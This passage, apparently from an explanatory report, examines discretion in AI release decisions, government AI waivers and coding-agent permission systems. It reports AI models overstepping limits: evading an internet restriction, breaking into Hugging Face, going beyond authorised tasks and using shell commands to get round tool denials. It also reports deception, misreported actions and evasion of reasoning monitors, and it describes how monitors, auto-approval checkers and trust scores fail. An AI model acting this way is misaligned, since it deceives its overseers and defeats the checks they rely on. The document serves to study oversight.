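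Later evidence supported that warning. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests differed, so both results may be correct, but they suggest opposite conclusions about whether Astra stays within its instructions.

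OpenAI had also disclosed a weakness in its monitoring, which relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway because it considered Astra better aligned overall and treated monitoring as a second line of defence. That decision may have been right, but it meant OpenAI was relying more on the model's good behaviour while that behaviour was becoming harder to check.

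### Models that developers held back

Later in September, OpenAI decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

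Mint's account suggests that the model's faults were connected to one of its strengths. OpenAI had made progress on "laziness", where a model gives up when a task gets difficult. But a more persistent model may also keep going when it should stop and ask for permission. The company had to choose how much of this behavior to accept for the sake of persistence.

OpenAI has not published a figure for the bar that Jain mentioned. It's therefore hard to tell whether the decision was a restrictive override or an ordinary application of the framework, which does require safeguards against a misaligned model at the higher capability levels. Either way, OpenAI gave up a product launch just before its annual developer conference.

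After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's leaders could expect blame if another model misbehaved, so they may have become more cautious for the same reason parole boards are. We can't tell from the shelving alone whether the staff's judgement had improved or the likely consequences of a bad release had become worse.

An incident that month involved a more precise rule. Under a procedure OpenAI had described in August for its most serious monitoring alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. On 20 September, an agent in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got around a restriction on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the alert was of the most serious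 kind, staff took far longer than the procedure allowed. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, which went much further than the procedure required.

Anthropic paused general releases in November 2026, eleven days after it first sold shares to the public. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* puts the proceeds at a record $81 billion. New shareholders would presumably have preferred more products sooner. Scripps News reports that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models. Unlike the pause, the wait has a fixed length, so an employee or outside evaluator could easily tell whether the company had kept to it.

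Holding back a release protects the public only from the dangers of public use. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying a November Axios report, describes unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. A developer can therefore be strict about releases and still take considerable risks with the same models internally.

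### Why these cases don't give a rate

The table lists the decisions by how they affected the published rule or, where there was no clear rule, the developer's usual process.

| Decision | What the rule or process called for | What decided it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Review by a joint safety board | Microsoft went ahead without it | Looser |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Tests, user trials and expert opinion, with no fixed weights | Good metrics outweighed testers' doubts | Looser than the testers' doubts suggested |
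| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | A case that the model was below the research threshold | Mainly a survey of 16 staff | Looser than the tests alone could justify |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, label | High if the model reached the threshold | Caution, without definitive evidence | Tighter |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, safeguards | Misalignment safeguards, on the critics' reading | OpenAI's reading of unclear wording | Looser, but disputed |
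| GPT-6 Astra, label | Critical if it could attack many hardened systems | A broad reading of mixed evidence | Probably tighter |
| GPT-6 Astra, development | A halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards | Selective pauses, then safeguards and label together | Arguably looser |
| GPT-6 Astra, release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Leadership's judgement, with limited cyber access | Within the rule |
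| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No published standard for staying within scope | Staff found its behaviour not good enough | Tighter |
| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | No duty to pause | The chief executive's decision | Tighter |

The table's row counts don't show that discretion loosens the rules about as often as it tightens them, because they depend on how cases are divided. Astra takes up three rows and could as easily have had one. The table also leaves out most of the routine releases in which staff applied the rule and nobody objected, so it doesn't show how often developers depart from their rules.

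The public cases are also not a fair sample. Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, who have good reason to announce that they have held back a dangerous model. The India test became known through a former employee, and a watchdog group drew attention to the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI admitted its mistake over GPT-4o only after users had seen the result.

Suppose a developer tightened its rules in four decisions and loosened them in twelve. If it announced all four tighter decisions and outsiders discovered only three of the looser ones, the developer would look slightly stricter than its rules to the public, even though it had loosened them three times as often as it had tightened them.

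## Exceptions and waivers in government rules for AI

Government rules for AI often include conditions under which someone may set them aside. An agency that sets a rule aside under those conditions hasn't broken it, but doing so frequently can weaken the rule.

Suppose a city requires a fire inspection before a nightclub opens. The fire chief may let a club open for two weeks while it waits for an inspector, if she posts her reasons on the door. This is a controlled exception because someone other than the owner grants it, it lasts for a fixed time, and customers can read the reasons for it. It would be a loophole if the owner could decide on his own that the club was really a restaurant and needed no inspection, without having to tell anyone.

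The chief's decision is a waiver, which means a named official has stated in writing that a requirement need not be met in a given case. By granting one, she acknowledges that the rule applies, so a local newspaper could count how many she grants. If a club instead calls itself a restaurant, it drops off the list of nightclubs and there is no waiver to count.

### Waivers for US federal agencies

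The US government's main rules for its own use of AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect things like people's rights, health, or access to jobs and credit. A tool that recommends which benefit claims to refuse would usually qualify, but one that takes meeting notes would not.

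Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, keep it under human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and invite feedback. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must examine the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices for a system or stop using it.

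An agency's chief AI officer can waive any required practice for a particular system. The officer must conclude in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground fits cases where the safeguard itself would do harm, for example if a hospital had to switch off a sepsis-detection tool until an assessment was finished. The second is looser, since most safeguards impede work to some degree and the officer decides how much is unacceptable.

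The waiver has strong controls. OMB forbids the chief AI officer to delegate the decision. She must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary of her reasons, and recertify the waiver every year. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency that keeps a system off its public list must still publish the number of practices it has waived for that system. But the same officer is also responsible for promoting AI in her agency, and she doesn't need OMB's approval to grant a waiver. Some agencies have stricter rules. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

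The memorandum also gives agencies two other ways to avoid the practices.

| Route | Who decides | Ground | How long | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Chief AI officer | The practice would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Until revoked, with yearly certification | OMB within 30 days; the public, in summary |
| Finding that a use is not high-impact, although OMB presumes it is | "An appropriate agency official" | The use does not meet the definition | No end date | Chief AI officer; OMB on request; the public, in summary |
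| Pilot | Chief AI officer | Limited scale and duration | No stated maximum | Participants, when possible |

An official who wants to avoid the practices has good reason to prefer a finding that the system isn't high-impact over a waiver. The finding exempts the system from all the practices and stands until someone reopens it, while a waiver covers only the practices it names and the chief AI officer has to defend it again each year.

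### What agencies have reported

Agencies have relied on extensions and reclassification far more visibly than on waivers. The memorandum that M-25-21 replaced set a deadline of 1 December 2024 for similar safeguards. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* records 227 uses of AI that affected people's rights or safety as of mid-December 2024. Of these, 206 had received extensions of up to a year. OMB reviewed the agencies' reasons, but the deadline still didn't apply to about 90% of the uses it was meant for.

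*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, later counted 351 such uses in the 2024 inventory. If none of the additional uses had an extension, the share with extensions would fall to 59%. M-25-21 gave agencies a new deadline, 16 months after the first.

FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies labelled 445 of about 3,600 uses high-impact for 2025. They decided that another 110 were not, even though OMB presumes that uses of that kind are high-impact. Many agencies explained that the AI's output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. AI systems often inform a person who then decides, and it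 can be hard to tell how much the AI contributed. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

Brookings also compared uses it could identify in both years' inventories. Of those that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 were labelled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight uses gained the label for the first time. The earlier rules covered AI that controlled or "significantly" influenced an outcome, and some of the 32 may have dropped out because the government openly narrowed the rule, so their removal doesn't prove that agencies were evading it.

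The change in definition can't explain the changes that agencies made a year later, around the April 2026 deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records management system, and the Energy Department removed it from two Microsoft Copilot tools. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four uses back to development or retired them. Some of these changes were probably right. An office assistant like Copilot might not be the principal basis for any important decision, and if Veterans Affairs stopped using the four systems, it did what the rule required. But outsiders can't tell whether the deadline prompted agencies to correct mistakes or to avoid the requirements without seeing the reasons for the changes.

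Neither Brookings nor FedScoop gives a government-wide number of waivers under M-25-21. FedScoop found that most agencies didn't mention any, and it describes only one in detail. The Energy Department waived independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that finds lessons learned in documents. The department had listed the tool as not high-impact, so under its own classification the tool didn't need a waiver.

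Agencies may be granting few waivers partly because they can miss a requirement without one. A low number is a good sign only if agencies are following the practices. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Some agencies have since filled in the missing fields, including Veterans Affairs for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but according to its updated inventory, nobody had completed the independent review.

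### When human review takes a system out of the rules

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) explains how agencies should apply the words "principal basis" to hiring. Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. In his view, a tool that ranks applicants is typically not high-impact if an official reviews the whole application, can trace each score to the agency's criteria, and would reach the same result from the documents themselves. If officials approve the AI's output without independently reviewing the record, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact "notwithstanding the nominal review step".

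An agency that meets this test honestly may save little time by using AI. If 400 people apply for a job and each application takes ten minutes to read, a full review takes about 67 hours. An agency that uses AI to avoid most of that reading probably doesn't meet the test. But the agency itself judges whether it meets the test, and a nominal review may not be apparent from its written record.

### Article 6(3) and a tool that ranks applicants

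The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets them.

Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a provider may decide that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm and doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for a human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things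 like their performance at work.

Recruitment is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk unless Article 6(3) exempts it. The company selling the tool might argue that the ranking only prepares for the recruiter's assessment, since she can read the applications in any order. But a recruiter with 400 applications may read only the top 30, in which case the tool has in effect rejected the other 370. Even if she read all 400, the exemption would not apply, because the tool profiles applicants by using their personal data to evaluate how well they would do the job. A listed tool that profiles people is high-risk regardless of who makes the final decision.

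If the company instead sells software that only converts CVs to a common format, the exemption probably applies, because this is a narrow procedural task that doesn't evaluate anyone. A tool that flags applicants who lack a required licence is a harder case. It checks a fact rather than predicting performance, but an error could end someone's application.

Under Kupor's guidance, an American agency could use the ranking tool outside the high-impact rules if its officials reviewed applications diligently. The EU's bar on profiling applies however diligent the reviewer is.

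Before selling an exempt system, the provider must document why it is exempt and register it in an EU database. The provider must also show that documentation to national authorities on request. In 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the duty but reduced the information providers must enter. Nobody has to approve the provider's reasoning in advance, but authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

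### Article 46 and the postponed dates

Article 46 is closer to the fire chief's waiver. As enacted in 2024, it lets a national regulator authorise a particular high-risk system before the conformity assessment is complete. The regulator can do this only for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

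The regulator must still conclude that the system meets the Act's main requirements, so the exception only postpones the formal assessment. The regulator must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

In an emergency, the police or civil protection authorities may start using a system and request authorisation during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using it immediately and discard the results. This prevents further use of the results, but it can't undo an arrest the police have already made. The notice to other governments may leave out sensitive police information, and Article 46 doesn't require the regulator to tell the people affected.

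Neither exception has a record of use yet. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and postponed the high-risk duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, gives the delay as 16 months for listed uses such as recruitment and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

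The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the deadline because technical standards and national arrangements for checking systems were late. The delay resembles the American extensions of 2024, except that the EU changed the date for everyone through legislation, while OMB reviewed requests one by one. A general delay is fairer to companies that don't know how to ask for an extension, but it also gives extra time to those that don't need it.

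### Urgent military need

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its January 2023 version requires senior officials to review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some weapons, such as operator-supervised systems that defend ships against incoming missiles, don't need this review.

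The deputy secretary of defense, who is more senior than the reviewers, may waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon for "urgent military need", but cannot waive the legal review. The urgency condition is harder to enforce than these limits, because many needs are urgent in a war and the commanders who want the weapon often know most about how urgently they need it. Outsiders may also be unable to see the evidence of urgency. A law passed in December 2024 requires the department to report to Congress each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, so legislators may learn of decisions that the public does not.

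### Urgency, poor fit and self-judgement

The best reasons for allowing exceptions are urgency and poor fit. A hospital shouldn't have to switch off a useful warning system because a form is late. A rule that covers all recruitment software will cover some harmless products, such as the CV converter. Regulators could narrow the category, but they might then miss a dangerous product that nobody had thought of.

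These reasons justify different kinds of exception. Urgency passes, so an exception based on it should be short. If a chief AI officer renews a waiver granted for urgency for a third year, the agency has probably had time to do the missing test. A poor fit between a rule and a system can be permanent, but it usually affects many similar systems, so OMB could correct it for all of them by changing the definition.

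The main argument against exceptions is that the person who decides often gains from saying yes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider would save €200,000 by wrongly treating its system as exempt under Article 6(3), and that there is a 2% chance of an authority catching it. A provider that cared only about money would be deterred only by a fine above €10 million:

€200,000 ÷ 0.02 = €10 million

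The AI Act caps such fines for small companies at 3% of annual turnover, so a company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. Most providers also care about their reputation and obeying the law, but an honest provider can still be too optimistic about its product.

Publishing exceptions would help only if someone with a reason to object read about them. A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked her, let alone that its provider claimed an exemption. Competitors, journalists and campaign groups are more likely to search a public register, but they need enough detail to tell software that only converts CVs to another format from software that ranks applicants.

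## Human approval of what AI agents may do

A programmer working with an AI agent faces dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), whereas a government official may grant a few waivers a year. Each of the programmer's decisions is small, such as whether the agent may install a package or delete a folder, but a wrong answer can let the agent wipe a hard drive.

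### From a request to a standing rule

An agent acts through software that can check each action before carrying it out. Suppose Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, tries to run a project's tests with the command "npm test". The software compares the command with a set of rules. Educative's *permissions and access control* explains that a match with a deny rule cancels the command whatever the model's reasoning, and a match with an allow rule lets it run. If neither matches, the software asks the user for permission. Some agents also have ask rules, which WorkBuddy's *Permission Rules* defines as requiring approval every time.

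Anthropic's documentation shows the prompt for this command. The user can refuse, approve, approve and switch to automated review, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands that begin with "npm test". Plain approval covers one run. "Don't ask again" creates an allow rule, so later commands that match it run without a prompt. The rule is permanent in that project folder for shell commands, which are typed instructions that run programs, but for file edits it lasts until the end of the session.

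A refusal blocks one action, but the agent may find another way to the same goal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 77 of them, shell commands provided a way around the rules on the agent's built-in tools. For instance, an agent denied the use of its file-reading tool could still display a file with a shell command.

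### What one "always allow" covers

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. The agent asks to search the sales folder for prices, and the user, tired of prompts, clicks "Always Allow". Later the agent searches the user's whole home folder without a prompt, because the permission covers the search tool in every folder. If the user has also clicked "Always Allow" for the email tool, the agent can send what it finds to anyone.

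The user made one judgement, about prices in a sales folder, but gave permission for every file the tool can reach. "Always allow" works roughly as if a parole board's decision to release one burglar also released the next one.

Shell commands raise the same problem. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to replace one word in one file. Codex displays a dense script and offers not to ask again before running "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who accepts also approves later edits that she has not seen.

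Many programmers go further and write broad rules themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with a rule. A rule that allows Python allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete a folder as well as run a test.

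In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval while the agent worked. They point out that "always allow" clicks only widen what an agent may do, and that no product had a principled way to narrow it again. Li and colleagues built a system that offers narrower standing permissions, such as searching only one folder, and asks again when the agent goes beyond them. The 16 people who tried it granted these permissions 3.5 times as often as permissions for a whole tool. The trial was very small and run by the system's designers, but it suggests that some people click "always allow" because they have no narrower option.

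### Amazon's score for agents

An agent's permissions can also depend on a score, much as parole does. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes one such design. The design marks an agent out of 100 on each of five measures over its last 50 actions, then combines the marks into one score using fixed weights. The marks below are invented.

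| Measure | Weight | Agent's mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: does it complete tasks correctly? | 25% | 90 | 22.5 |
| Safety: does it stay within its limits? | 20% | 95 | 19 |
| Consistency: does it behave predictably? | 20% | 85 | 17 |
| Compliance: does it reason first and respect guardrails? | 20% | 80 | 16 |
| Efficiency: does it avoid waste and needless retries? | 15% | 80 | 12 |
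| Total | 100% | | 86.5 |

An agent with a score of up to 40 points may only read and list things. From 41 to 70 it may also write, but a person must approve high-risk actions. From 71 to 90 it may execute and modify, and the system flags anomalies for review. Above 90 it has full access, and people check its work only afterwards. Every agent starts in the lowest tier. To enter a higher one, it must stay at least 5 points above that tier's lower limit throughout a 50-action period. For example, entering the 71–90 tier requires a score of at least 76 throughout that period.

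Operators can lower the score by rejecting what the agent proposes. If they reject 30% of its actions, its safety mark can't exceed 70. That cuts the safety points from 19 to 14 and the total to 81.5, so the agent stays in the same tier. Even if they rejected everything and the safety mark fell to zero, the total would be 67.5, which is still enough for the agent to be allowed to write. AWS therefore adds a separate minimum for safety, and an agent that falls below it drops a tier immediately. In this example the minimum matters more than any of the weights, but the post doesn't give a value for it.

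People can also intervene outside the score. An operator can block all of an agent's actions with an emergency stop, and whoever configures the system can change the weights and the tier boundaries. Like the Texas parole board, that person could move an agent into a better category even if its behaviour had not changed.

The design also has a weakness if operators stop reading what they approve. An operator who approves everything never triggers the cap on safety, so careless approvals count as evidence that the agent is safe and help it reach the top tier, where nobody checks its actions in advance. AWS partly guards against this by inserting test cases with known correct behaviour. The post is a vendor's description and reports no results, so it is not evidence that the design works.

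### How carefully people answer prompts

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 post. Most requests are harmless, so these rates alone don't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. This suggests they evidently exercise judgement on some things, though they may reject a plan just because they prefer a different one.

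An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent, and partway through replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with its own automated review. But the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction before the prompts could be considered a working safeguard.

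*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Almost half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that close checking defeats the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, said he would read nothing and just test the result.

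These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people who answer a survey about permissions may care more about the subject than most. Still, they seem to choose sensibly which requests to check closely. About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

### When approval fails

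Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting called "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. In another report, a user of the programming agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so it could clear up duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

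The reports come mostly from software forums and social media between February 2024 and March 2026. People post about disasters and not about harmless approvals, so 105 out of 290 isn't the rate at which approval fails. The user was also usually not the only cause. The model's mistakes contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, and weaknesses in the surrounding software contributed in 218.

### Letting users write the rules

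If people answer prompts badly, they might do better by deciding calmly in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

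Some participants had to approve or refuse every action. Others saw only the ten actions that a model referred to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

People who decided every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with 54% for people with automated review and 40% for people who had written their own rules. The gap of 20 percentage points between deciding every action and writing rules is statistically reliable (95% interval 8 to 32), but the gap between automated review and writing rules is not, after Yan corrects for multiple comparisons.

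The rules themselves allowed few unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Perhaps people who have just written rules assume that anything still reaching them is fairly safe, but the study wasn't designed to test this. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

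People may also welcome an action they didn't request. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked whether the assistant could phone the airport to confirm a flight said yes, which is hard to call a failure of oversight. But outcomes in the rules group were no closer to the preferences participants had stated beforehand than outcomes under automated review, so the rules don't seem to have got people more of what they wanted.

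In the automated review group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. Being asked about 10 actions instead of 18 did not by itself make people stricter. But a session of 18 actions is short, and everyone in the study did much better than Anthropic's testers. The descriptions were in plain language and concerned everyday matters, which may be easier to judge than a shell command.

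### Showing reviewers more

What the prompt displays also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays, with 20 volunteers per display.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
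|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers approved far fewer unsafe requests when they had more evidence, and only slightly fewer harmless ones. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain: after adjustment, approvals of unsafe requests fell by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance.

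At these speeds, reading 100 prompts would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the best display. Someone who already finds prompts tiresome is unlikely to spend the extra half hour. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which would keep participants alert, whereas a programmer may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one. The fuller display therefore looks most useful for a small number of serious decisions.

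### Handing the review to a model

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A second model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or outside what the user asked for. It sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to decide. Auto mode also ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python programs, because dangerous commands would otherwise skip the check.

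In the experiment where testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89%. It let through 6 that the testers had refused and blocked 800 that they had approved. But its error rate varies widely between tests. The highest figure, in the last row, comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account of an outside stress test. The other figures are Anthropic's.

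| Test | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | Missed 7% (12% before) |
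| 128 deliberately ambiguous situations | Missed 81% |

The 17% is probably the most relevant to ordinary work, because it comes from real cases in which an agent was trying to help and overstepped. But it is based on few cases, about nine of them misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 81% shows how badly the check can do when the user's wishes are unclear, not how often auto mode fails in normal use.

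Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. With a 17% miss rate, auto mode would stop about 8 of them and block about 40 harmless ones. By the override test, auto mode is better than letting every action through if a dangerous action does more than about five times as much harm as a needless block. It almost certainly does, because an agent that is needlessly blocked usually finds another way to proceed.

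Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have involved different kinds of work.

Wang and colleagues argue that no model can replace people here, because only the user knows what she meant. Auto mode's mistakes partly support this. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it, a mistake that a user who read the prompt would not make. Anthropic says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But few users seem to review carefully, so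 for most of them a checker that sometimes misreads their wishes may still be safer than approving actions themselves.

### The opposite failure to parole

In a single month, Alabama's parole board refused to release at least 115 people whose scores favoured release. The board used its own judgement too much, or at least far more than its guidelines called for. Anthropic's testers mostly used too little judgement, approving 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands.

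The difference probably comes from who is harmed by a refusal. When a board refuses a prisoner's request, the prisoner suffers the consequences, while the board risks blame if it approves. A programmer who refuses an agent's request delays her own work, and approving it usually does no harm. When it does, she may not find out. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

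Giving people more opportunities to use discretion would therefore make matters worse. Each extra prompt leaves less attention for the others, until people approve requests with only nominal review and the permission rule has weakened.

### Have the agents earned this trust?

Some standing approvals reflect trust in an agent rather than fatigue. A programmer who has watched an agent run the same tests fifty times learns nothing from a fifty-first prompt, and a standing approval saves her attention for riskier actions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% said they supervised an agent less once it had proved reliable. It would be odd to call this negligence, since people come to trust new colleagues in the same way.

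People's permission choices also appear stable enough to turn into rules. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant could share in hypothetical situations. Their answers were consistent within similar contexts, and a model trained on them predicted further decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when only high-confidence predictions were counted. But participants often gave more permission than was appropriate, and a system that accurately predicts such choices will also give too much.

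If approvals reflected well-founded trust, users should still notice a plainly dangerous request. Anthropic's testers mostly didn't, and they noticed less as the session went on. That decline could come from growing trust as well as tiredness, because the earlier prompts had all been harmless. Any such trust was misplaced, since a run of safe requests is little evidence that a plainly dangerous command is safe. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as proof that the user wants the same decision in future.

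An agent should also be trusted only with what it has shown it can do. Fifty good test runs justify a rule that lets it run tests without asking, but not a rule that lets it run any Python program. Trust should shrink after the agent fails or changes. AWS notes that a model update can make an agent that was accurate on Monday unreliable on Tuesday. Claude Code stores a "don't ask again" answer for a shell command in a settings file, so approval a user gave while working with one model would carry over to the next.

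The earned-trust argument is therefore strongest for narrow rules about frequent actions that are easy to undo. Even a rule allowing "npm test" is broader than it looks, because the command runs whatever the project's test script contains at the time. Several popular agents, including Codex and Cursor, can edit project files by default without asking. An agent with both permissions can rewrite the script and then run it without prompting the user who approved the original tests.

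## Ways to limit and test human discretion

A limit on discretion has to address the way people misuse that discretion. A cap on overrides might have restrained Alabama's parole board, but it wouldn't stop programmers from approving an agent's requests without reading them. Some limits also need hundreds of decisions to work, but an AI developer makes only a few major releases a year.

### Override budgets

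An institution with an override budget lets each official depart from the rule only a fixed number of times in a period. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model how a sensible official would use such a budget. Their example is a caseworker who places homeless households. The rule gives each scarce place to the needier of two households, but she can override it if the other household would benefit more. An override she uses now is one she can't use later, so she should use it only if

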